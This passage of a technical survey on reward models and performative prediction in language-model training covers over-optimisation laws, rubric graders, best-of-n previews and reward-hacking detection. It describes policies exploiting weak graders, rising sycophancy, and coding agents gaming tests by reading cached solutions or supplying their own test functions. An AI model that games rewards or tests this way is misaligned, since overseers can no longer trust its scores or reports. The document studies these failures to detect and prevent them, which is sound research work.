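where f(x) is the model's prediction, k is the strength of the feedback and s(x) is a stable signal that the model doesn't affect. Suppose a site predicts how long visitors will watch two videos. On quality alone they would watch the first for one minute and the second for two, and each predicted minute adds 1.5 minutes of watching because the site displays the video more prominently. Under plain retraining, the predictions grow without limit.

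If the team adds a penalty of δ times the squared prediction, each round gives

new f(x) = (s(x) + k · old f(x)) / (1 + δ)

With δ = 1, the predictions settle at two minutes and four. Visitors watch for twice as long, so the amounts are wrong, but the second video's prediction is double the first's, as its quality warrants. An error in the initial ranking would shrink by a quarter each round. Hardt concludes that retraining preserves the stable signal's ranking of the alternatives but not their absolute values. This mathematical result depends on the response having roughly this form.

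The same reasoning applies to language models trained on their predecessors' text. OpenAI found that outputs full of references to goblins had entered later fine-tuning data. In Hardt's model, if 90% of each round's text comes from the previous model and 10% from a fixed human source, the excess of such a habit over its level in the human text shrinks by 10% per round and takes 22 rounds to fall to a tenth of its initial size. This result applies to training that imitates text, but a reward that favours the habit would keep renewing it.

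### Learning how the data respond

A team with an estimate of the distribution map could calculate a candidate's performative risk before deploying it. Usually, the team first deploys several models and fits a formula for how the data change with θ, for instance that each record shifts by a fixed multiple of θ. Then, in the "plug-in" step, it treats the formula as correct and searches for the model with the lowest performative risk.

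Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report an analysis of this approach by Licong Lin and Tijana Zrnic. The loss from using an estimated map comes partly from choosing the wrong kind of formula and partly from having limited data. Quadrupling the data halves the loss from limited data but doesn't reduce the loss from the wrong formula. Methods that assume only limited sensitivity avoid the loss from a wrong formula, but with ten parameters they could need about 2,000 times the data to halve their error. A roughly correct formula is therefore often the better choice when data are scarce.

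In Hardt's model, the team could have calculated both the stable point and the optimum after two rounds. The coin's parameter changed by 0.2 and then by 0.04, and dividing the second change by the first gives ε = 0.2. The first retraining gives μ = 0.2. But if the coin's own bias had drifted during those rounds, the ratio of the changes would have reflected both the drift and the response.

Teams would often prefer to learn the response from a single existing log. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) studies when this is possible for predictions that affect outcomes but leave people's features unchanged. The method trains a second model to predict the outcome from the features and the first model's prediction. The team can then enter a different prediction to get the expected outcome.

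Usually this fails, because the old model always gives the same prediction for the same features. If the coin's log comes from θ = 0.2 with ε = 0.2, the +1 coin lands heads 74% of the time. A coin with μ = 0.24 and no response to forecasts would produce the same log. (The subsidy records in the discussion of Lucas had the same ambiguity between foresight and habit.) Mendler-Dünner and her co-authors prove that no method can separate the two explanations without further information, and describe three situations that supply it:

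- **Random variation in the predictions.** If the +1 coin sometimes receives a forecast of 60% and sometimes 80%, it will land heads 72% and 76% of the time. The difference of 4 points for 20 points of forecast gives ε = 0.2. The log can then support conclusions about any new model whose predictions the old one sometimes made for the same features.
- **A model more complicated than reality.** Suppose repayment really depends on income in a straight line, while the bank's score follows a curve. If repayment follows the curve too, the score must be affecting it.
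- **Predictions that come in steps.** A bank may accept applicants above a cutoff and reject those below. Applicants just either side of it are nearly identical, so a jump in their outcomes reveals the effect of the decision.

The last two also require that the prediction's effect not depend on the person's features. Otherwise, for example, a cutoff reveals the effect only on people close to it. In tests on census data with simulated responses, the second model transferred well to very different predictors in all three situations. Where the log was not enough to identify the effect, the results were worse when the model included the predictions. Mendler-Dünner and her co-authors recommend small updates and stress that none of this is possible unless the team records its predictions.

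Randomising also has drawbacks. A lender would have to assign interest rates partly by chance, which regulators may not allow. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) shows that without randomised deployment, a team needs extra assumptions to estimate how a retrained model will change outcomes. One option is to measure the actions through which predictions take effect, such as the treatments doctors choose after an alert.

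They also give an example in which retraining does harm. A system warns doctors about high-risk patients, the doctors treat them, and bad outcomes fall from about half of patients to about 3%. The developers then retrain the system on the new records, in which the treated patients look safe, so it stops giving warnings and outcomes get worse. A team revising a rubric could make the same mistake. If a penalty for dangerous dosage advice works, the log will contain almost no such advice, and the penalty will appear to make no difference when the team re-scores the log without it.

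The people in the data may also respond differently from the wider population. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) analyses cases in which an app's predictions affect both its existing users and the wider population. In the worst case, the existing users fulfil the predictions while the population defies them, so the model looks most accurate on the data the team can see.

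How quickly agents respond also matters. Kehrenberg and co-authors point out that traffic may adjust to a new navigation system within hours, whereas borrowers could take years to learn what a lender rewards. Data collected while agents are still adapting reflect neither their old behaviour nor their final behaviour. Kehrenberg and co-authors knew of no project that had recorded a distribution map in the real world by deploying a series of models, so most of the evidence in this field comes from mathematics and simulated responses.

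### Rewards that make behaviour jump

To apply the framework to a reward change, let θ be the weights in a rubric and D(θ) the responses that a model gives after training on that rubric. Question C is about true value, so the loss is −V. This loss doesn't depend on θ, because a reviewer would give an old response the same mark whichever rubric was in force. In the feverish-child example, the decoupled risk is therefore −6.4 for every new rubric. A rubric affects true value only through steering, which a backtest leaves out.

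The preview made by reweighting the log does include it. The preview is a plug-in model of D, with the formula for the ideal policy as the assumed map. The formula also shows how sensitive the map is. For two responses to the same prompt, the share of one rises by at most

1 / (4β)

for each point added to its lead over the other. With β = 1 that is a quarter, and with β = 0.01 it is 25.

Suppose the team awards w points per warning sign instead of one point and changes nothing else. The table compares w = 0.02 with w = 0.05.

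| β | Share of page-long lists, w = 0.02 | Share, w = 0.05 | Average V, w = 0.02 | Average V, w = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% | 1.5% | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| 0.25 | 1.7% | 2.1% | 8.3 | 8.4 |
| 0.01 | 19% | 83% | 8.2 | 2.5 |

Re-scoring the log would show the average reward rising by about 0.02 points, whatever the value of β. With a strong or moderate penalty, the change is as harmless as it looks. With a very weak penalty, a change of 0.03 points replaces most of the good answers with lists. The error limit still holds in the last row, but it is little help because it allows for a fall of nearly seven marks out of ten.

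Without any penalty, no finite ε is large enough. The ideal policy gives all its probability to the highest-scoring response, so it switches completely when another response takes the lead by any margin. The distribution map then has the kind of jump that made retraining alternate forever. A team could enter a similar cycle if it adds a penalty for long lists, removes the penalty once the lists have disappeared from the log, and then sees the lists return.

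Models of perfectly rational people also have jumps, because an applicant's best response can change abruptly at a cutoff. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that real populations often don't behave this way, because people differ and make mistakes. A strong optimiser comes closer to the theory. Actual training runs soften the jump by stopping before the optimum, and they can't switch to a behaviour that the model never produces. But a distribution map requires the same reward to always lead to the same data, and this may not hold when the outcome depends on the length of the run and on what the model happens to try.

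To limit the backtest's error using the distance between two rewards' scores, the team would need the largest difference over all the responses that training could reach. The logged responses may not show that difference. Two rubrics could score every logged response identically and differ only on a trick too rare to appear in the log. Their distance on the log would be zero, and a limit based on it would wrongly rule out any error.

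A safer measure is how far the policy itself has moved. If true value is a mark out of ten, a standard inequality limits the change in its average to

10 · √(KL / 2)

where KL is the divergence between the new policy and the logged one. This requires neither ε nor any assumption that behaviour changes smoothly. But it is loose. At 0.7 nats, the figure for β = 1 in the original example, it allows a change of 5.9 marks, when the actual change was 2.4. At 2.7 nats it allows more than the whole scale. The team also learns the divergence only by training the model, at least part of the way.

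## From reward-model accuracy to the behaviour of the trained model

Developers usually choose a reward model by testing it on stored responses. The test set records which response to each prompt is better, and accuracy is the share of prompts on which the reward model picks that response. This backtest answers question A. Several research groups have also trained policies with the reward models they tested, so their results show how well accuracy predicts the answer to question C.

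### Predicting best-of-16 and predicting training

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the broadest comparison. Its 1,865 prompts cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, relevance and questions with several right answers. Most prompts come with one good response and three bad ones, so random guessing would score about 25%. The best reward model scored 84.1%.

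They first compared these scores with results from best-of-n sampling. Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model that has had only supervised fine-tuning, wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven standard tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction following. Each of 113 reward models then selected the response it scored highest for each prompt. The average quality of the selected responses correlated at 0.87 with the benchmark score, so the benchmark predicted best-of-n performance well.

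They also trained the same language model by reinforcement learning with 17 different reward models. Before this training, the language model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Reward models with very low benchmark scores produced weaker policies, but those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 produced policies that were about equally good. The averages of these policies came close to 60.3, the result of training directly on the same preferences without a reward model.

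Some reward models with top benchmark scores did much worse than this. They were built on Llama 3.1 Instruct, which shares a base model with Tulu but had different later training. Results also dropped when the reward model was trained on preferences about a different set of prompts. The difference in lineage had the largest effect, and a weaker KL penalty didn't remove it. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model, instead of using the finished reward model.

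Best-of-16 is easier to predict because the policy never changes. Selection moves the output only 1.8 nats from the starting policy, and every response the reward model scores comes from that policy. In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores responses from a policy that its earlier scores have already changed. The flat stretch may also be partly due to Malik and colleagues' use of the best checkpoint from each set of runs, since a policy that improved and then deteriorated could look as good as one that stayed good.

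### Why an accurate reward model can be a slow teacher

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the gaps between scores matter too. They define the reward variance for a prompt as the variance of the reward across the policy's responses to that prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two random responses.

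The usual training methods make a response more or less likely according to how far its reward lies above or below the policy's average. If the reward model gives almost the same score to everything the policy is likely to write, these differences are tiny and the policy barely changes. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to gain a fixed amount of reward grows at least as fast as the variance of these scores to the power −1/3. A variance a thousand times smaller makes the minimum time ten times longer. The bound applies to gains in true value as well as in proxy reward, even if the reward model ranks every pair of responses correctly.

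The covariance formula for light training leads to a similar conclusion. Taking true value V as the feature,

rate of change of the average of V as 1/β increases = correlation of V and r₁ × standard deviation of V × standard deviation of r₁

Accuracy mainly affects the correlation, while reward variance determines the last factor. In the feverish-child example, dividing every score in the new rubric by ten leaves the ranking and the 0.92 correlation with V unchanged. But after training with β = 1, average true value reaches only 6.8, compared with 8.8 under the original scores. With β = 0.25, it reaches 7.9 under the compressed scores but falls to 4.2 under the original ones, because the policy trained on the compressed scores doesn't move far enough for the page-long lists to dominate its responses.

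Variances can be compared only between reward models on the same scale, so Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on a common scale. They then trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with six of them. Five had been trained on comparisons between responses, and the share of prompts whose responses were generated by Pythia itself ranged from 0% to 100%. The sixth ranked all responses perfectly, but its scores were close together. A separate reward model stood in for true value. The table gives the correlations with the gain in true value after one pass through the training prompts.

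| Property of the reward model | Correlation with gain in true value |
|---|---|
| Reward variance under the starting policy | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the starting policy's responses | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on stored responses from other models | −0.51 |
| Average of reward variance and accuracy | 0.94 |

The negative correlations do not mean that accuracy is harmful, because there were only six reward models and the perfectly accurate one was designed to make training slow. Training with accurate reward models also reached a given true value with less KL divergence, and in long runs the inaccurate ones could cause reward hacking. But measured accuracy depended on which responses were used for testing. The reward model trained only on other models' responses was 76% accurate on stored responses and 59% accurate on Pythia's own. The one trained only on Pythia's responses was 63% and 66% accurate,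 respectively. A backtest on the stored responses would have favoured the first, yet Razin and colleagues found that reward models of this kind worked poorly for training.

Reward variance also explains why no reward model is best for every policy. Suppose a reward model gives one point to answers that include a derivation and zero to all others. If a policy includes a derivation in half of its answers, the reward variance is 0.25. If it includes one in only one of every thousand answers, the variance is about 0.001, and learning will be slow. When Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models, the reward model that raised true value the most depended on which language model was being trained. One of the four had the highest reward variance for every policy and raised its own score the most, but it was inaccurate, and true value didn't rise to match.

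A team can measure reward variance before training by sampling several responses per prompt from its starting policy. How much low variance matters depends on the training algorithm. GRPO, a widely used one, divides the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation. This reverses a uniform shrinking of the gaps between rewards, like the one in the feverish-child example, but it can't separate responses that received identical scores.

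### Errors that matter and errors that don't

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, again using another reward model to supply the true values. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the gain in true value was always below 0.4, and in some settings it was negative.

They argue that accuracy is a poor guide partly because it counts every mistake equally. If a reward model misjudges a bad response but still scores it below the policy's average, training will usually make that response rarer. Errors on responses that the starting policy almost never gives also have little effect at first. But in their proof, the starting probability below which a response can be ignored shrinks exponentially as training continues, so an exploit that starts out at one in a million can still matter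 in a long training run.

Some reward-model errors even help training. In a simulation by Shang and colleagues, the best response was worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all the rest −1. When the mediocre response was much more common at the start, training made it dominant first. Nearly all the responses were then the same, so the reward variance was close to zero and progress stalled. When the researchers wrongly scored the mediocre response at −1, training went straight to the best one.

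This matters for rubrics that give partial credit. Shang and colleagues trained a language model on prompts with two extra instructions each, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave a point only for following both. If the model already followed one instruction far more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach both. When the model initially followed the two about equally often, both rewards tended to work. There were exceptions, including cases where only partial credit worked. A backtest would tend to favour partial credit because partial credit distinguishes half-right answers from wrong ones.

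Shang and colleagues also tested a modified accuracy measure that does not count a mistake if every inferior response still scores below the policy's average. It usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with them also stayed below 0.4.

A reward model can also prefer the right response for the wrong reason, which ordinary accuracy does not detect. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two reward models that write an explanation before giving a verdict. Their accuracies differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. The study used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter language model, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. One policy kept improving on tests of general ability, science, coding and instruction following, while the other's results collapsed.

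They then checked the explanations behind the correct verdicts. The reward model that led to the collapse had given an unsound explanation for 37% to 62% of them, depending on the benchmark, compared with 20% to 40% for the other reward model. As an illustration, suppose someone describes a presentation that went badly, and the reward model correctly scores the sympathetic reply higher, but does so because that reply has bullet points. This mistake doesn't lower the reward model's accuracy on stored responses, but in training, a policy can earn the same reward by adding bullet points to an unsympathetic reply.

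Two reward models are too few to show that the explanations caused the difference, and another language model judged whether the explanations were sound. But Lai and colleagues also trained reward models to give sound explanations, and policies trained with those reward models did better, which supports the idea that the explanations matter. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) also found that a reward model with a higher benchmark score didn't necessarily lead to a better policy. Training with its 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to produce ever longer responses, whereas response lengths were much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

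### The rise and fall of true value

The results so far compare reward models with each other. A team also needs to know how far it can train a policy against the one it has. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on comparisons labelled by this "gold" model. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's gold score.

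The gold score rose at first and later fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fitted the results:

best-of-n: gain in gold score = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gain in gold score = d · (a − b · log d)

Here a and b are positive numbers fitted separately for each method; a describes the early gains and b how quickly they fade. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b). Suppose two reward models both have a = 1, but b is 0.1 for one and 0.3 for the other. At 0.25 nats their gains are 0.48 and 0.43, which would be hard to tell apart in a small test. At 9 nats the gains are 2.1 and 0.3, because the gold score for the second reward model peaked at 2.8 nats and then fell.

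A log contains better evidence about a than about b. If the proxy reward and true value follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, the ideal policy gains ρ·σ·√(2·KL) in true value, where σ is the standard deviation of true value. This gain is a straight line in d that never turns down, and a team can estimate its slope by re-scoring. Gao and colleagues similarly point out that adding independent, normally distributed noise to the true reward makes the true gains smaller than the proxy gains but cannot make true value fall. The fall in true value must come from something else, such as responses for which the relationship in the log no longer holds.

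Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for n up to 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000, or about 10 nats. Larger proxies gave higher peaks. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance.

However, KL figures don't carry over from best-of-n to reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gains and over-optimised later, so a team that found a peak in the gold score at 6 nats with best-of-n could not take 6 nats as the limit for its training run. The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. In their experiments, a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early, but they warn that this result may depend on the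 training settings.

### How far a given number of comparisons can take a policy

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simplified model in which every possible response has an independent, normally distributed true value. They prove that

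gain in true value ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where

- σ is the standard deviation of true value across the possible responses;
- K is the largest KL divergence from the starting policy that the team allows, in nats;
- M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model;
- p is the fraction of all possible responses that could serve as answers to a given prompt, which stands for how much comparisons on some prompts help with others.

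The bound combines two limits. The first is that a policy K nats from its starting point can't raise the average of a normal distribution by more than σ·√(2K), whatever it knows about the responses. The second comes from the data, because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM could answer a given prompt. The comparisons provide no information about any other response, so a policy can at best pick the highest-valued of those 2pM. On average, the highest of that many normal values is at most σ·√(2·log(1 + 2pM)) above the mean.

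For example, take M = 300,000 and p = 0.001. Then 2pM is 600 and log(601) is 6.4, so the gain can't exceed 3.6 standard deviations. Allowing the policy to move further than 6.4 nats doesn't raise this limit, and doubling the comparisons to 600,000 raises it only to 3.8. Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing K in step with log(pM), because a smaller budget wastes information and a larger one risks over-optimisation. The bound levels off as K grows but never falls, so it doesn't capture the decline that Gao and colleagues measured, which happens when a reward model gives confident scores to responses for which it has little training data.

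To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The gold model labelled 300,000 comparisons, 300 for each of 1,000 prompts. The researchers trained proxies on between 600 and all 300,000 of these comparisons, then applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192. For each proxy they recorded the highest average gold score at any n. If the number of comparisons limits the gain, this peak should be linear in √(log M).

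The line fitted closely, explaining 97% to 99% of the variation in the peaks (R²) for all three proxy sizes, both with best-of-n and with the exponential reweighting used earlier to preview adaptation. Its R² fell to around 95% or 96% when random noise reversed about a third of the labels. A line in √M explained only 72% to 80% in the results reported for the smallest and largest proxies. The exact shape is less certain than these figures suggest, because a line in log M fitted almost as well as the first line. For the smallest proxy those two fits were statistically indistinguishable, and with noisy labels log M did slightly better. The solid finding is that returns diminish very quickly, so each doubling of the data adds only a little.

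The "true" reward in these experiments is itself a 70-billion-parameter model, which may miss qualities that people care about. A policy that reached the highest possible gold score could still be exploiting the gold model's flaws. Aouad and colleagues also trained no policies. They varied M by adding prompts, so their results can't separate the value of more comparisons from the value of more varied prompts. They leave tests with human preferences and trained policies for later work. Until those tests are done, the formula is better used to judge whether more data is worth buying than to set a KL limit for a particular run.

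### Reward models that go out of date

A reward model learns from a limited set of responses, usually written by the starting policy. Ackermann and colleagues explain why its accuracy then falls during training. No reward model can match human judgement everywhere, so fitting one means choosing where the errors should be small. Standard training makes them small on the starting policy's responses. Once the policy writes different responses, a different compromise would fit better. More comparisons from the starting policy don't help, because they only pin down the old compromise more precisely. (Lucas's objection to estimating θ from more data was the same.)

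In one illustration of this, a policy chooses points on a plane and a very small neural network serves as the reward model. The network accurately ranked points near the starting policy. As the policy moved away, the network's accuracy dropped, and the true reward rose and then fell.

Ackermann and colleagues tested off-policy correction, the remedy described earlier, which retrains the reward model on reweighted old comparisons. They trained a 1-billion-parameter policy to summarise posts, using labels from a gold model. The gold model rated the policy's summaries above the reference summaries 63% of the time after standard training, 71% after one correction and 74% after two. When GPT-4.1 nano provided both the labels and the final judgements instead, the win rate rose from 57% after standard training to 70% after two corrections.

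The reweighting may account for only part of this improvement. Each time Ackermann and colleagues retrained the reward model, they also reset the KL penalty to measure distance from the current policy instead of the original one. In a separate set of single runs, standard training won 59.6% of comparisons, and resetting the penalty alone raised this to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with one correction and 71.7% with two.

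The weights were also nearly equal, because the researchers raised each probability ratio to the power of 0.001 to control noise. This turns a ratio of a million into a weight of 1.014. Without this step, the effective sample size could be very small. The experiments therefore support updating the reward model and the penalty partway through training, but they are weak evidence that reweighting old comparisons can replace collecting new ones. A team that can afford new labels would do better to collect them on the current policy's responses, since those labels would also directly test the reward model's accuracy on the responses it now scores.

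### Rubric scores and independent judges

A grader with a rubric can fail in the same way, even though its criteria are written in plain language. Mahmoud and colleagues tracked this during training by having a panel of three stronger language models re-grade the policy's responses with the same rubrics. They compared a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B.

They first ran what amounts to a backtest, using the untrained policy's responses to 1,000 medical prompts. The weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of criteria and the strong grader on 92.1%. The weak grader gave undeserved credit on 10.3% of criteria and the strong grader on 4.8%. A team on a budget might well accept the weak grader based on these figures.

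During training, the researchers graded responses to 300 test prompts every 25 steps. For the criteria that the training grader had newly credited since the previous check, they calculated how much of that credit all three panel members rejected.

| Medical training run | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| Undeserved credit before training, as a share of all criteria | 10.3% | 4.8% |
| New credit that the whole panel rejected | 39%, rising to 65% | 15% to 21%, with no upward trend |
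| Score on HealthBench, a separate medical test | Peaked at 0.293, then fell | Still rising at the end, at 0.316 |

The first two rows have different denominators, so their sizes aren't directly comparable, but the difference in their trends is important. By the end of training, the panel gave no credit for most of what the policy was learning to do for the weak grader, while the weak grader's own scores kept rising. On HealthBench, the policy lost a quarter of its gains between steps 200 and 450. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak grader in much the same way as the original 7-billion-parameter policy.

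The kinds of error were more predictable than their number. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 cases of undeserved credit into three groups of roughly equal size: the response met only part of a criterion, the grader inferred a statement that the response never made, or the grader accepted something on the same general topic as the criterion. The proportions hardly changed during training and were similar for both graders, although the weak one made about seven times as many errors. By carefully reading the grader's mistakes on logged responses, a team could therefore learn what the policy is likely to exploit, though not how often.

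The panel is too expensive for many teams to run at every checkpoint, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a measure that needs no outside judge. They have the policy write responses with the rubric in view, then compare how likely it is to write those same responses with and without the rubric. The two probabilities move closer together as the policy learns the rubric's criteria. In all four main runs, the measure's correlation with the panel's scores was between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak grader, it stopped improving partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores.

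A stronger grader corrects mistakes in applying the rubric, but not flaws in the rubric itself. Judges rated overall quality on a seven-point scale without seeing the rubric. Their ratings of medical responses fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak grader and by 0.95 points after training with the strong one. For science responses, the ratings fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

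*Rubric Dropout* found the same pattern with a newer policy, Qwen3-8B, and tests from outside the training data. Every 20 steps, the training grader and a stronger grader from another developer scored the same responses. On medical questions, both scores rose until about step 240, when the stronger grader's score peaked at 31.2%. It then declined while the training grader's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger grader's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak.

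The proposed remedy is to leave out a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria at every step, so that no single criterion is a constant target. Late in training, this raised the 8-billion-parameter policy's score from the stronger grader by 1 to 2 points in medicine and 6 to 7 in science. It raised the best score reached at any point much less, by about two points at most. A team that stopped training when the stronger grader's score peaked would therefore have gained little from the remedy, but it could not have identified the peak from the training grader's score, which was still rising.

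## Forecasting the response before a full training run

A stronger grader can show that training has gone too far, but only after the team has run the training. The team can find out sooner by using a small amount of compute to produce limited adaptation, then measuring the true value of the resulting responses. The options range from selecting among the old model's responses to training a small model on the new reward.

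### Best-of-n sampling

The team can use the new reward for best-of-n sampling from the old model, then have reviewers or a stronger grader mark the selected responses. This requires no training, and increasing n optimizes more strongly for the new reward.

To see how far selection moves the policy, let u be the share of the old model's responses that score below a given response. For an ordinary response, u is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Selection makes each value more or less common by a factor of n·u^(n−1), and the KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor over the selected responses. Since log u averages −1/n for the best of n,

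KL = log n + (n − 1) · (average of log u) = log n − (n − 1)/n

With n = 16, this gives 1.8 nats. Each further nat multiplies the number of responses needed by about 2.7, so 10 nats takes about 60,000 responses per prompt and 20 nats takes 1.3 billion. Gao and colleagues generated fewer responses by using one large batch to estimate the results for every smaller n.

The table applies best-of-n to the feverish-child example.

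| n | KL from the formula | Actual KL | Share of page-long lists | Average V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1% | 6.4 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 4% | 8.9 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 15% | 8.7 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 2.1 | 47% | 5.7 |
| 256 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 92% | 1.7 |

At n = 16 the average still looks good, but about one in seven of the selected answers is a page-long list, compared with one in a hundred in the log. Reviewers would notice the increase after reading a few dozen of the selected answers.

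The actual divergence is lower than the formula suggests because many responses in this example have the same score. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula is an upper bound, although many earlier papers had treated it as exact. It is accurate when no response is likely enough to turn up twice among the n draws. With two equally likely outputs, the divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, however large n is. The same limit applies if half of the old model's responses already get full marks on a rubric, because selection can't distinguish between responses with tied scores.

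Reinforcement learning and best-of-n selection can respond quite differently to the same reward. Selection uses only the order of the scores, so β doesn't affect it. If the page-long list scored 0.01 points above the best answer instead of one point, best-of-64 would still return lists almost half the time, but training with β = 0.25 would keep them to about 3% of responses. Selection also can't make any response more than n times as common. Best-of-16 would raise the trick that occurs once in a million responses to at most 16 in a million, while the ideal policy would use it 90% of the time.

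Gao and colleagues found that divergence in nats isn't comparable between best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the divergence in reinforcement learning grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Proxy score is a better basis for matching a best-of-n preview to a training run, but early in training, their reinforcement learning policies gained less gold score than best-of-n did for the same rise in proxy score.

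The main limitation of best-of-n is that, in practice, it can't raise scores as far as a long training run can. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 16 responses averages 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, whereas an ideal policy 10 nats from its starting point averages 4.5. Matching that by selection would take more than 100,000 responses per prompt. A good result from best-of-16 is therefore only weak evidence that a reward will hold up in a long training run, but a bad result is strong evidence against the reward because the flaw must already be fairly common.

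### Searching for flaws

Best-of-n finds a flaw only if the old model happens to produce a response that exploits it. A team can instead train a model to look for flaws. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, do this with a language model called the Hacker and a small classifier called the Auditor, while the reward model stays fixed. The Hacker learns to maximise

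r(x, y) + λ · log a(x, y) − β · KL

where a is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that a response is genuine and λ sets how much that estimate counts. The middle term penalises exploits that the Auditor already recognises, which pushes the Hacker towards new ones.

The Auditor detects exploits from the reward model's internal activations. To get examples of exploits for training it, Beigi and colleagues select the Hacker's responses that earn more reward than the human-preferred response but differ from it in the features that usually separate preferred from rejected responses. They then train a new policy and reduce its reward whenever the Auditor flags a likely exploit. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model. An answer counts as sycophantic if the model abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees.

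| | Sycophantic answers | Response length in tokens | Gamed coding tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's responses | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| Reward reduced by the Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

The Auditor learned about exploits only from the Hacker, yet it suppressed most of them in a separately trained policy, so the Hacker had evidently found many of the flaws that ordinary training exploits. Reward scores alone would not have revealed them. In a test set of high-scoring responses, the average reward was 0.91 for genuine responses and 0.89 for exploits. The Auditor's average estimate of the probability that a response was genuine was 0.89 for the genuine responses and 0.21 for the exploits.

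A search confined to one kind of task can underestimate the damage. A Hacker trained only to game coding tests also gave sycophantic answers 58.7% of the time, up from 36.2%, although nothing in its reward favoured sycophancy. The method also targets flaws in how the reward model generalises from its training data, so it may miss a bias in the human preferences themselves.

Automatic tests can have exploitable flaws too. Before training the agents described in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi had a separate agent look for ways to pass coding tasks without doing the work, such as recovering a solution left in a cached file. The agent started from exploits seen in early experiments and found many others that had never appeared in training. Developers blocked these exploits and ran the agent again, which exposed more, and repeated the process until it could not find a successful exploit in any task.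 Reinforcement learning for the larger model cost $2.6 million, so discovering the same flaws midway would have been expensive.

Confirmed hacking stayed below 2% of attempts throughout training, though this figure excludes any hacks that went undetected. The low rate can't be attributed to screening alone, because a grader also set the reward for confirmed hacks to zero. Xiaomi kept auditing during training in case the changing policy found shortcuts that the agent had missed.

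A search of this kind lists flaws but doesn't estimate the chance that a model will find them during training. The research group EleutherAI tried to estimate that chance in *reward hacking indicators*, using coding problems with planted exploits. The group fine-tuned a copy of a model on exploits and had the copy write out its reasoning. They then gave the opening words of that reasoning to the original model, counted how often an exploit followed, and used importance weighting to correct for how rarely the original model would have started that way.

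At the first checkpoint, the method estimated an exploit rate of about three in a billion, while direct sampling gave about three in ten thousand. Early exploits mostly followed innocent-looking reasoning, which the deliberate openings didn't cover. The trend in the estimates was more useful, since a few early checkpoints were enough to distinguish the exploits that later became common from those that didn't. However, this test mostly compared a model fine-tuned on exploits with models fine-tuned on other data, and it involved no reinforcement learning.

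### SimHack, a simulator of reward hacking

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) presents a simulator that forecasts when reward hacking will take over a training run. The simulator learns from low-compute runs of a small model, then predicts runs of a larger model with different training settings.

The models in the experiments write code for programming problems. A response earns half a point if the code compiles and three points if it passes either the full set of hidden tests or a weaker check with a loophole. In the main experiments, a model can pass the weaker check by supplying its own test function. A detector labels each response as correct, hacking or other. The onset of hacking is the first training step at which at least half of the responses are hacks.

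SimHack leaves out the text of the responses and the billions of parameters in the model. It keeps only three probabilities for each problem, one for each label. The starting values come from 1,024 responses to each of 992 problems, which the model writes before any reinforcement learning. Each simulated training step then works as follows:

1. The training recipe determines which problems come up and how many responses each one gets, typically 16 problems with 16 responses each. The simulator draws a label for every response from the current probabilities.
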